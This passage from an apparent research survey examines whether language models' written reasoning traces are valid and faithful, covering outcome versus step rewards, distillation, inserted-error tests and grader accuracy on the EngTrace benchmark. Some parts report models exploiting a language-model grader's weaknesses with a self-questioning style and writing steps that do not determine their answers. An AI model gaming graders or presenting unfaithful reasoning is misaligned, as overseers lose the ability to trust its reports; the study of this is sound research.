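The mathematical argument requires α to be greater than β, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge may not always hold. α and β may have been close in the chess experiment. A model can choose a good move without accurately stating the chance of winning, so rewarding the move does little to preserve accurate statements of that chance.

Another test by Kim and colleagues supports this explanation. They altered the win rates in a trace so that a different move looked best, then let the model choose. The model changed its choice in 94% of positions after process supervision but in only 42% after outcome-only training, which suggests that the win rates had much less influence on the move in the second case.

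The format of the traces probably mattered too. Fine-tuning had taught the chess models to make a fixed set of claims, some of which were very hard for them to get right. Wen and colleagues' model could write whatever steps helped it solve a problem. Long competition problems are also hard to solve without working through them, so valid steps are more likely to help the model reach the right answer.

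Tests on a wider range of tasks fit this account. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome-only rewards on 40 tasks. They measured how much the answer depended on the trace by cutting the trace short at different points, and this dependence fell on 19 tasks. They also tested whether another model could work out an answer from the trace without seeing the question, and this measure fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

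Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer the same tasks without a reasoning trace. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, this worked about 5 points better than training with reasoning. On tasks where at least one measure had ended up high, training with reasoning was 18 points better. Outcome-only rewards seem to preserve useful traces mainly on tasks that require them.

A model that has memorized an answer can also produce it without the reasoning trace. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen3-4B model with outcome-only rewards. In some solutions, the model made a series of confused steps and then suddenly wrote the correct result. The researchers had it answer the same problems without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83%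 of the problems with sudden jumps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of flawed solution.

Mang and colleagues consider memorized answers a likely cause. A model that has memorized an answer can be right even when its steps are wrong, which raises β and weakens the incentive for valid reasoning. This may explain why Wen and colleagues found their clearest improvement on AIME 2025, a competition held after their original model's training data ended.

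### How rewards for steps can fail

Rewarding the steps helps only if the reward measures the right thing. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with several mixtures of answer and step rewards. The step reward was the share of steps whose results matched a reference solution, with a penalty for very long traces. They then checked whether the traces were valid on 45 questions.

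| Reward | Correct answers, full test | Valid traces, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 33.1% | 25 |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 18 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 27 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 10 |

The model rewarded only for its steps gave the most correct answers and the fewest valid traces. The abstract describes its steps as more valid than those of the answer-only model, but the results table shows the opposite. The step-rewarded model's traces were often much too long and contained repetitions and contradictions. A step can match a number in the reference solution and still make no sense where it appears. With one training run per reward and only 45 questions, the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the drop to 10 valid traces is probably real.

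Where no program can check the steps, researchers often use another model as the grader. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that such graders can be biased and that a model may learn to exploit their weaknesses. Kim and colleagues may have seen this when they used GPT-4o-mini to reward chess analysis. The model they were training began to write informal traces full of apparent self-questioning, perhaps because the grader scored this style as if it were careful reasoning. Other graders rated its analysis well below that of the model trained with the chess engine. GPT-4o, for example, rated it 2.2 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the engine-trained model.

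More specific instructions can make a model a better grader. Mang and colleagues gave their grader a separate marking scheme for each problem. After training with this grader, at least one of 1,024 attempts was correct throughout on 62.6% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 26.7% after outcome-only training. Training with the grader also reduced the sudden jumps to correct results by 71%.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues trained a 4B model to find flawed steps behind correct answers. Correct answers with valid reasoning earned 1 point, correct answers with flawed reasoning earned 0, and wrong answers earned −1. Early in training, when most answers are wrong, a score of 0 is above average, so GRPO encourages flawed solutions with correct answers. Once valid solutions outnumber wrong answers, 0 falls below average and GRPO starts to discourage the flawed solutions. The share of flawed reasoning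 then declined during training, and accuracy on competition problems was higher than with outcome-only rewards.

*Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) uses programs that can already solve the task, rather than learned graders, to check each action a model takes. This extends the approach beyond chess and arithmetic, but only to tasks for which such a program exists.

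## Distilled reasoning models: whether the answer depends on the written steps

DeepSeek trained the R1-distilled models in earlier sections only to imitate R1's output, with no reinforcement learning afterward. In January 2025, it had R1 generate about 800,000 worked solutions, according to The Sequence, an AI newsletter. The company filtered these for correctness and readability, then fine-tuned the smaller models on them. Those were Qwen models from 1.5B to 32B and Llama models of 8B and 70B.

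### How a student can copy the form of checking

This fine-tuning adjusts the student's parameters to make each next token of the teacher's trace more likely. Suppose the teacher wrote 17 × 6 = 112 and continued, "Wait, 17 × 6 is 102." The student can easily learn that "Wait" often follows a calculation. Learning to write "Wait" when the calculation is wrong is much harder, because the student has to detect the mistake. The training never tests whether it can, since the teacher's trace already includes the correction.

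Two findings are consistent with the worry that distilled models may copy the style of their teachers' reasoning more than its substance. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025), the tokens whose ranking changed most after distillation were mainly stylistic, such as "wait" and "But". *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared teachers and students among 14 models. The students wrote long traces like their teachers, but the length of their traces matched problem difficulty less closely (a correlation of 0.34, versus 0.64 for the teachers).

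Frequent self-correction is also a poor sign of success. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that 32B thinking models corrected themselves in 61.3% of responses and ordinary instruction-tuned models in 11.3%. Self-correction was associated with an accuracy gain of 18.3 points at 2B but only 1.7 points at 32B. This is a correlation, and models may correct themselves more on hard problems, which would hide some of the benefit.

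Adding explicit corrections to the training data may not be enough either, since Wu and colleagues found no significant improvement when they tried it. But imitation can teach more than style, because the 4B model trained to imitate 7,500 proofs nearly doubled its score on one set of proof problems, even before reinforcement learning.

### Which traces small models learn from best

Li, Yue and colleagues fine-tuned ten Qwen2.5 and Llama models on solutions to the same 7,500 competition problems. One comparison was between long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, and short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary chat model. The other was between solutions from Qwen2.5-72B and those from the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

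| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3% | 43.4% | 39.7% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9% | 47.2% | 48.9% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0% | 59.3% | 59.5% | 53.0% |
| Llama 1B | 15.8% | 19.5% | 16.5% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3B | 32.5% | 33.1% | 32.8% | 31.2% |
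| Llama 8B | 35.2% | 31.5% | 25.6% | 25.1% |

All five students with 3B parameters or fewer did better with short traces, and all the larger ones did better with long traces. The differences for individual students are not very reliable. For Qwen2.5 3B, two problems on AIME 2024 account for 1.3 of the 3.1 points between short and long traces. The evidence on teacher size is weaker. Li, Yue and colleagues write that models up to 3B do better with smaller teachers, but both 3B students did slightly better with the large teacher.

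The 3B students did best when trained on a mixture of long and short traces. Qwen2.5 3B scored 45.9% with one long trace for every four short ones, higher than with either kind alone. Li, Yue and colleagues suggest that small models learn best from text close to what they would already write, and that a few long traces add something new without moving too far from it.

The amount of data may also matter. He, Shafique and colleagues (2025), in *The Valley of Code Reasoning*, distilled programming skills into two small models and found that scores first fell as they added data, then rose steadily. If the same happens in mathematics, 7,500 long traces, about a hundredth of what DeepSeek used, could have been enough to lower the smallest students' scores but too few to raise them again.

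A correct final answer is a poor guide to whether a reasoning trace is good training data. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.5B to 9B parameters on a stronger model's traces that all ended in a wrong answer. The smaller models could still do better than when trained on correct solutions written by people. One reason is that the stronger model's text is closer than human text to what the smaller models would generate. A trace with a wrong answer can also contain many valid steps.

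Lee (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, found that reasoning traces make worse training data when the teacher knows the answer in advance. The damage came from instructing the teacher to argue toward the answer, rather than from merely showing it the answer. Filtering for correct answers can't detect this damage, so Lee recommends hiding the answer from the teacher.

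Student models may also need facts that a reasoning trace doesn't supply. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) found that copying reasoning patterns without new knowledge helped on easier questions but hurt on the hardest ones.

### Training on correct and incorrect steps

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati directly tested whether the steps in training traces need to be valid in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama models (1B and 8B) and Qwen3 models (1.7B and 8B) on questions about overlapping events. For example, one question lists a man's jobs with their dates and asks where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975.

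The researchers paired the correct answers with different kinds of trace:

- R1's own long traces, kept only where R1 had answered correctly
- short summaries of those traces, written by GPT-4o-mini
- explanations of the answer, also by GPT-4o-mini
- verified traces, which a program built by naming the relation between the events ("during") and quoting the relevant fact
- deliberately wrong traces, which named the wrong relation and quoted an irrelevant fact

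Three of the four models, all but Qwen3-8B, answered most accurately with R1's traces. All four answered least accurately with the verified traces and the deliberately wrong ones. People who read samples of the traces rated the verified ones easiest to interpret and R1's hardest, nearly the opposite of the accuracy results.

Comparing the verified traces with the deliberately wrong ones isolates the effect of validity, because the two share a format. On this task, validity made little difference to the answers. R1's success doesn't show that invalid steps are better than valid ones, because its traces may have been mostly valid and were much longer than the verified ones, which contained only two statements.

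The task may not need written steps. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), the same researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on the questions and answers without traces, and its accuracy rose from 6% to 60%. Even when a model does write steps, they can matter little. Llama 1B, trained on wrong traces, named the wrong relation on the museum question, quoted a job at an air force college in 1959, and then gave the correct answer.

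Valid training steps matter a great deal for end-to-end accuracy, though. A model that perfectly imitates wrong traces has an E of zero, however many answers it gets right, so a developer who wants usable traces has a reason to train on valid ones even if A stays the same. The 2022 experiment by Uesato and colleagues fits this, since imitating human solutions gave about the same A as outcome-based training but a narrower validity gap.

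Training a model on valid traces doesn't guarantee valid output. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* reports that correct traces led to correct solutions on only 28% of test problems. If that figure is a share of all test problems, it measures E, not the chance that a correct trace leads to a correct answer.

An experiment with tiny models suggests why wrong steps paired with right answers might also harm faithfulness. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained three-layer transformers from scratch on arithmetic that wraps around at 97. A typical chain is 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, because −1 wraps around to 96. In some chains, the researchers replaced the intermediate result (18 in this example) with a random number but left the final answer unchanged.

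If the random number is 50, the chain becomes 2 × 9 − 19 → 50 − 19 → 96. A model that calculates from the written step would get 31 and be marked wrong, while one that works from the original question would get 96. When such errors were rare, the models learned to use the written step, probably because one operation is simpler to learn than two. Above a certain error rate, they learned to skip it.

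In Bhambri and colleagues' wrong traces, the step is always wrong, so using it would never help. Filtering a teacher's traces by final answer could have a similar but milder effect, because the filter keeps flawed steps that happen to precede a correct answer. It is unknown how common such traces would have to be to affect a pretrained model.

### Repairing, following or ignoring an inserted error

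Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the trace by inserting an error partway through and letting the model continue. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) used this test, and others that changed the trace in different ways, on a 175-billion-parameter model.

For example, a teacher buys 3 boxes of 24 pencils and hands out 20 pencils. The correct steps are 3 × 24 = 72 and 72 − 20 = 52. The researcher changes the first step to 3 × 24 = 82.

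| Response | What the model writes next | Answer | Does the answer follow from the written steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the error | "Wait, 3 × 24 is 72. 72 − 20 = 52." | 52, correct | Yes, from the corrected step |
| Follows the error | "82 − 20 = 62." | 62, wrong | Yes |
| Ignores the error | "So 52 pencils are left." | 52, correct | No |

Repairing the error is good for both the answer and faithfulness. Following it is bad for the answer but is evidence of faithfulness, since changing the step changed the result. Ignoring it gives a correct answer that the written steps don't support. If the model had made the original mistake itself, only ignoring it would clearly add to the validity gap. A strict grader would also fail the repaired trace because it contains a false step, while a lenient one would accept the correction.

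A model that ignores the error may have memorized the answer, or it may have recalculated 3 × 24 internally without writing it down. The trace is unfaithful in either case, but a model that recalculates could probably also solve a new problem.

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, inserted five kinds of disturbance, including arithmetic errors and skipped steps, into the mathematical reasoning of 13 models. Larger models generally lost less accuracy, though not for every kind of disturbance. Some of that resilience could come from ignoring the written steps rather than repairing them, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

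The effect of an error also depends on where it occurs in the trace. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupted individual steps in traces from three model families and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer fell. Corrupting steps beyond about 70% to 85% of the way through had little effect, and sometimes raised confidence. A model is therefore more likely to appear to ignore an error inserted near the end.

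### Two opposite results on size

Anand, at PES University, used this kind of test to compare distilled models with reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. Mid-Thought State Perturbation inserts arithmetic errors into the models' reasoning traces on GSM8K's grade-school math problems. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini detected and recovered from the errors up to 90.2% of the time. The distilled models often ignored the error and still gave the correct answer. The rate at which they did so rose with model size, reaching 47.8% for Qwen 14B and 44.8% for Llama 70B.

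Anand concludes that distilled models use the trace as a "dummy scratchpad", which gives them room to compute without checking the steps. He bases this partly on the finding that the larger models' ten most likely internal predictions included the correct answer 94.1% of the time before they began to reason. Appearing in the top ten is a loose criterion, since GSM8K answers are mostly small whole numbers. Without the trace, accuracy fell to 33.9%, so the models needed to write something before they could answer most problems.

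The rise with size may also reflect larger students getting more problems right, rather than relying less on the written steps. Suppose a small student repairs 20 of 100 errors, ignores 20 and gets the other 60 problems wrong, while a larger one repairs 45, ignores 45 and gets 10 wrong. The share of errors ignored more than doubles, but in both models half of the correct answers come from ignoring the error. Comparing the students with their teachers doesn't isolate the effect of training either, because R1 is far larger than any of the students as well as differently trained.

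Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, seems to have found the opposite, that larger models follow their written steps more. Xin tested 25 models on a task with four letters in four boxes. The model reads a list of 2 to 24 swaps and writes out the full arrangement after each one. Xin then replaced one of the written arrangements with a different one and had the model continue.

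For example, the letters start as A B C D, and swapping the first two gives B A C D. Xin might change the result to C A B D. If the next instruction is to swap the last two, a model that follows the edit writes C A D B, and one that ignores it writes B A D C.

The next table shows how often Qwen3 models followed the edit all the way to the answer. It counts only problems where the model's own steps were correct up to the edited point.

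| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 38.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 58.3% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 93.4% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 93.4% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.3% | 99.6% |

Llama models showed the same rise, from 14% at 1B to 76% at 8B. Post-training hardly changed the results for Qwen3 models of 4B and larger. The large difference at 1.7B matches a difference in ability. The base version's steps were correct up to the edit on 53% of problems, compared with 93% for the post-trained version.

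Xin infers that small models depend less on their steps even when those steps are correct. The breakdown of responses doesn't support this well. Across all the edited problems, the post-trained 0.6B model followed the edit 18% of the time but returned to the true arrangement only 3% of the time. Otherwise, it mostly made new mistakes or gave no readable answer. No model in the breakdown returned to the true arrangement in more than 6% of cases.

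Counting only cases where the earlier steps were correct doesn't solve this, because a model can still make a mistake after the edit. Llama 3B, for instance, solved only 1% of problems with 24 swaps even when nothing was edited. A safer conclusion is that models of every size almost never bypassed the written arrangement, and that larger models were better at continuing from it.

The two studies differ in almost every respect that matters.

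| | Anand | Xin |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Distilled Qwen and Llama, up to 70B | Qwen3 with thinking off, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, up to 14B |
| Task | Grade-school word problems | Tracking swaps among four boxes |
| Inserted error | Wrong arithmetic | A different arrangement of the letters |
| How a model could recover | Redo a calculation from the question | Redo every earlier swap |
| Accuracy without written steps | 33.9% in the larger students | Chance level from four swaps upward |
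| Main measure | Correct answer despite an unrepaired error | Answer that matches the edit |

So the results don't conflict. A larger model can be better both at solving a word problem without written steps and at using written steps when it can't answer without them. There is a hint of this in Xin's data. With only two swaps, the post-trained Qwen3 models' accuracy without written steps rose from 9% at 0.6B to 58% at 14B, and Xin expects dependence on such short traces to fall eventually. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) similarly finds that task difficulty influences whether the trace has a causal role.

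These results don't show whether distillation itself makes a trace less faithful. Xin's finding about post-training doesn't answer that either, because Xin tested no R1-distilled models and ran the Qwen3 models with thinking switched off. Running both tests on the same Qwen models before and after distillation would separate the effects of task, size and training.

*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that larger models often had more trouble than smaller ones recovering from short, irrelevant thoughts inserted into their reasoning. Better recovery from arithmetic errors therefore doesn't mean that larger models can ignore any bad text in their traces.

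### Matched pairs of Qwen2.5 and R1-distilled models

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, came closer to isolating the effect of distillation by comparing instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with R1-distilled models of the same size and architecture. They compared pairs at 7B, 14B and 32B, of which only the 7B pair is small.

The researchers estimated when each model had settled on its answer. After every step, they used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal activity into predictions of the next token. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer's probability exceeded 30%, then checked whether the trace had already stated that answer. Alignment is the share of steps on which these two checks agree.

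| Size | Alignment, Qwen2.5 | Alignment, R1-distilled |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 72.4% | 71.9% |
| 14B | 50.1% | 55.7% |
| 32B | 66.3% | 55.7% |

Distillation barely changed alignment at 7B, raised it at 14B and lowered it at 32B. Nearly all the drop at 32B comes from one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, and without it the average difference is about 1 point. These results give little support to the idea that distilled traces become steadily less faithful as models grow.

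The kinds of mismatch changed more. In the most common kind, which the researchers call a confabulated step, the internal signal and the text don't match, but the probability of the answer barely moves. Usually the model seems to have already settled on the answer and continues to write. At 32B, distillation reduced confabulated steps from 57.6% to 37.4% of mismatches. But the total number of mismatches rose by almost half, so the number of confabulated steps fell only from 10,096 to 9,674. The main change was a sixfold rise in "contradictory states", where the signal strongly conflicts with what the model has written so far. Many of these may be cases where the model has not yet written an answer it already favors.

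At 14B, the average number of mismatches per question fell from 24.2 to 14.7. At 7B, the paper's main text reports that the share of confabulated steps rose with distillation, from 53.0% to 57.9%, but the appendix appears to give the figures in reverse, so the direction of the change is unclear.

A trace can be valid without being faithful. In one example, R1-distilled Qwen-14B had to find the fastest of five runners. After the first step, the probability of the correct name, Evelyn, was already 97%, but the model took ten more steps to calculate every runner's average speed. All the arithmetic was correct, so the trace would count toward E, although those ten steps may not have determined the answer.

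The logit lens can also miss reasoning that matters. In another trace, a Qwen2.5 model used a standard inequality to show that an expression must be at least 16. The measured probability of 16 stayed at zero during this step and jumped to 100% only when the model wrote that the minimum was 16. At least in this case, the measure seems to have detected when the model stated the answer rather than when it worked it out.

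Li, Yang and colleagues therefore also changed the traces. Replacing the text of confabulated steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, while replacing neighboring or random steps lowered it more. This is good evidence that many of the steps written after commitment don't affect the answer. Other parts of the trace clearly do, since average accuracy across five of the models was 27.0% when they answered directly and 68.6% when they reasoned in writing.

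## EngTrace: how grading errors change the measured gap

Every validity gap in the earlier sections depends on a grader, usually another language model, to decide which steps are wrong. The measured gap is too small if the grader misses flaws and too large if it flags valid steps. *EngTrace*, a benchmark of engineering problems, has unusually detailed evidence on both kinds of mistake because engineers labelled hundreds of solutions step by step for comparison with the automatic graders. In solutions with correct answers, fewer than half of the language-model judge's flags were real errors.

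### Problems with known intermediate values

Each problem comes from a template, a short Python program that picks realistic numbers, writes the question and works out the solution. One template asks for the peak flow of rainwater from a piece of land. Suppose 4 hectares shed 80% of the rain and 6 hectares shed 30%. The program first finds the average weighted by area, 0.50, then multiplies it by the rainfall (72 mm per hour) and the total area (10 hectares) and divides by 360 to get 1.0 cubic metre per second. A solution should probably contain the intermediate value 0.50, so the program can check for it.

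The benchmark has 150 templates from five branches of engineering, with 15 versions of each template. A program checks the final answer, looks for the intermediate values and recalculates any arithmetic it can read in the response. A language model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, judges intermediate values the program can't find and separately looks for errors in steps that the arithmetic check did not flag.

The table gives results for seven of the eleven models tested. The answer score gives half credit for partly correct answers.

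| Model | Answer score | Intermediate values found | Correct answers with flagged arithmetic | Calculations read per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 89.9% | 0.6% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 92.2% | 14.3% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9% | 89.2% | 7.5% | 3.3 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 96.9% | 89.7% | 5.8% | 3.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 94.2% | 88.4% | 9.9% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 89.2% | 23.2% | 10.2 |
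| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 81.2% | 14.7% | 3.8 |

None of the models with a published size is small (the smallest, gpt-oss-20b, has 21 billion parameters), so the results are more useful here as evidence about grading than about small models.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 have almost the same answer score but very different rates of flagged arithmetic. These rates depend partly on how much arithmetic a model shows. Qwen3-235B has a higher rate than gpt-oss-20b, but it shows almost three times as many calculations. If each of a model's calculations had the same independent chance of being flagged, that chance would be about 2.6% for Qwen3-235B and 4.1% for gpt-oss-20b, which reverses their order.

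### What the engineers found

Fifteen engineers, three from each branch, labelled the steps of 300 responses from five other models, including GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B. Comparing a grader's flags with these labels gives its precision (the share of its flags that are real errors) and its recall (the share of real errors it flags).

In responses with correct answers, the language-model judge raised 15 flags, of which 7 were real errors, a precision of 0.47. With so few flags, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. Together, the judge and the arithmetic check had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.36, meaning they caught about 64 of the 178 wrong steps the engineers had found in these responses.

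The arithmetic check alone had a recall of 0.43, higher than the check and judge combined. This is because the combined figure uses arithmetic flags recorded earlier, while the 0.43 comes from the check as the researchers now run it. Adding a judge can't reduce the number of errors caught, so the current check and judge together should find at least 43% of errors.

Most of these errors were very small. All but 3 of the 178 were calculation slips. The check flags, for example, 0.92979^(2/3) = 0.95300, where the correct value is 0.95263. When the researchers let the check ignore differences below 0.1%, its recall fell from 0.43 to 0.11, which suggests that most of the slips it had caught were smaller than that. The validity gap in the same responses would be much narrower if rounding slips didn't count as invalid steps.

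### Comparing the graders

The other studies also tested their graders, but in different ways.

| Study | Grader | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EngTrace* | A program and a language model | Engineers, 300 responses | Precision 0.70 and recall 0.36 behind correct answers |
| Molfese and colleagues | o1-mini | Experts, 2,421 traces | 87.0% of traces classified correctly, 89.8% of flawed traces caught |
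| Sheng and colleagues | Four specialized step checks | Human labels, about 80 solutions | Precision from 0.68 to 0.95 |
| Advani | Three language models | One another, 500 steps | Kappa 0.657 |

ReTraceQA's judge caught 89.8% of flawed traces, but that figure includes traces with a wrong answer, which are easy to catch because the judge has the answer key. Molfese and colleagues found that checking the answer alone catches 69.2% of flawed traces. If the judge caught all of those too, it caught about two thirds of the flawed traces with correct answers, which make up the validity gap, since (89.8 − 69.2)/(100 − 69.2) = 0.67. On CommonsenseQA, the same calculation gives a recall of only 45%. The judge also rejected between 15% and 23% of valid traces, depending on the benchmark.

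IneqMath's precision figures seem to describe the solutions the checks passed, because the judges' prompts use "True" for a sound solution. On this reading, the calculation check's precision of 0.68 means 68% of the solutions it passed were free of calculation errors. The published percentages imply that it caught only about 10 of 32 solutions with such errors and wrongly failed 1 of 47 without them. If the figures described the solutions it failed, the check would have wrongly failed most of the solutions without calculation errors, which is hard to reconcile with its 93% pass rate on test solutions.

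The check for logical gaps did much better, catching about 38 of 40. However, Sheng and colleagues chose the model behind each check by comparing candidates on these same solutions, so the checks may do somewhat worse on new ones. Even a few missed flaws matter when valid solutions are rare. Qwen2.5-7B had 70 correct answers, but only six of its solutions passed every check. If the checks together missed 5% of flawed solutions, about three of those six would be flawed.

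Kappa measures how much graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if two judges each marked a random 80% of steps as correct, they would agree on 68% of steps by chance. A kappa of 0.657 would then mean that they actually agreed on 89%. Advani reports how well the three judges agree with one another but not how well they agree with human graders, and judges can agree while all missing the same errors.

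In one of the grading methods *EngTrace* tested, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps they judged, excluding steps from Llama 3.1 70B's responses. People also find steps harder to judge than final answers. Agreement between the engineers (kappa) was 0.78 for steps and 0.97 for final answers.

### Correcting an observed flaw rate

If researchers know how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate the true share of flawed traces. They need its recall and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of valid traces that it wrongly flags. The observed rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

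observed rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a grader with 90% recall and a 15% false-alarm rate flags 30% of traces. The estimated share that should be flagged is (0.30 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15) = 20%. In 100 traces, the grader would correctly flag 18 of those 20 and wrongly flag 12 of the other 80, for a total of 30.

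| Out of 100 traces | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 flawed | 18 | 2 |
| 80 valid | 12 | 68 |

Here, 18 of the grader's 30 flags are correct, a precision of 60%. If only 5 of the 100 traces were flawed, the same grader's precision would fall to 24%. Low precision can therefore result from flaws being rare rather than from poor grading. This may partly explain why the engineering judge's precision was 0.47 for traces that led to correct answers but 0.64 across all responses.

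The estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. In the same example, the estimate would be 25% if the false-alarm rate were 10%, and 14% if it were 20%.

Correcting for grading errors can also raise a flaw rate. On average, 6.8% of IneqMath solutions failed the calculation check. Given the recall and false-alarm rate implied by the published figures, the true share would be about 16%. This estimate is very uncertain because it relies on a sample of 32 flawed solutions.

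If a grader's error rates are the same for every model, they make differences between models look smaller. With 90% recall and 15% false alarms, a fall in the true rate of flaws from 50% to 20% would be measured as a fall from 52.5% to 30%. Such errors can't explain why the flawed share of correct answers fell with model size in ReTraceQA, and would have made that fall look smaller than it was.

But o1-mini's error rates were probably not the same for every model. Its measured false-alarm rate on CommonsenseQA was 17%, yet it flagged only about 4% of Llama 8B's correct answers on that benchmark. Putting these figures into the formula gives a negative number of flawed traces, which is impossible, so o1-mini's false-alarm rate on Llama 8B's answers must have been far below 17%.

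The judge may recognize valid traces more easily when they come from larger models. Larger models may also make subtler mistakes that the judge misses. In either case, some of the narrowing with size would come from the judge. Molfese and colleagues could test this by calculating recall and false alarms separately for each model, using their existing labels, which cover roughly 350 traces per model.

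### Long traces and hidden reasoning

A judge that checks every step has more chances to wrongly flag a valid step in a long trace than in a short one. If each valid step has an independent 3% chance of being wrongly flagged, a valid five-step trace has a 1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14% chance of at least one wrong flag, and a valid twenty-step trace has a 46% chance.

Now suppose a terse model writes five steps and a reasoning model writes twenty. For each model, 20% of the correct answers have flawed reasoning, and the grader catches 90% of those flawed traces.

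| | Terse model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| True flaw rate | 20% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 14% | 46% |
| Observed flaw rate | 29% | 54% |
| Estimate if the false-alarm rate is 14% for both | 20% | 53% |

The reasoning model looks almost twice as unreliable, and a correction based on short traces hardly helps. In practice, false flags are probably not independent, since a judge that misinterprets a question may flag several steps for the same reason. That would reduce the effect of length. Longer traces also give a model more chances to make real mistakes, so some of the extra flags may be correct.

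Advani also trained a fast classifier to predict which traces the judges would consider flawed, using features that included the number of steps and the length of the trace. Of the traces it flagged, the judges had marked 88% as flawed. This figure only measures agreement with the judges, and if they are biased against long traces, the classifier could learn the same bias.

Hidden reasoning has the opposite effect, because the checks in *EngTrace* cover only the solution a model presents, not the reasoning text that some models return separately. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used a median of 3,060 tokens per response, and the median for reasoning tokens alone was 2,380. Qwen3-235B has no separate reasoning mode, so the checks covered all its written work. This may partly explain why they flagged its arithmetic so much more often.

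GPT-5.4 answered 450 of the problems twice, once without reasoning and once with it. Reasoning reduced the share of correct answers that contained flagged arithmetic from 11.7% to 2.7%. The model may have calculated more accurately, or it may have made and corrected its mistakes in the hidden text. Either would improve the presented solution without showing whether the full trace was valid.

A fairer comparison would grade the same kind of text from both models, such as a finished solution of similar length, and measure the false-alarm rate separately for each model. Grading the full traces would require false-alarm rates for traces of different lengths.

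### Should an abandoned attempt count as an error?

Reasoning models often write something wrong and then correct it. For example, a model might write, "80 × 0.2 = 16. No, 15% is 0.15, so 80 × 0.15 = 12." ReTraceQA's annotators looked for the first wrong step, so this trace would fail under a literal reading of their rule. IneqMath's more lenient instructions allow a solution to try particular values to explore a problem, as long as its conclusion doesn't depend on them.

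The choice matters most for reasoning models, because they correct themselves more often than ordinary chat models. Counting every abandoned attempt as an error would widen their validity gap even where the correction produced the right answer. For measuring whether an answer depends on flawed reasoning, it makes more sense to excuse a wrong step if the model clearly withdraws it and doesn't use it later. If the model wrote 80 × 0.2 = 16 and then answered 12 without withdrawing that step, the error would still count.

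A program can find some of these cases. *T²* (2025), a paper about adjusting how much models reason about a question, counts a "retrace" when a response contains more than one marked answer, or a phrase such as "let me rethink" followed by a different answer. Researchers could use this rule to select traces for separate grading. But it would miss corrections to intermediate steps made before any answer, and it doesn't show whether a revision was an improvement.

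### What deterministic checks solve and miss

A deterministic check follows fixed rules and always produces the same result for the same text. It works well for arithmetic. An expert confirmed 171 of 189 flags that *EngTrace*'s arithmetic check raised on the tested models, and the check raised none on the 6,875 calculations it checked in the reference solutions. The check doesn't have to solve the problem because the template supplies the correct values.

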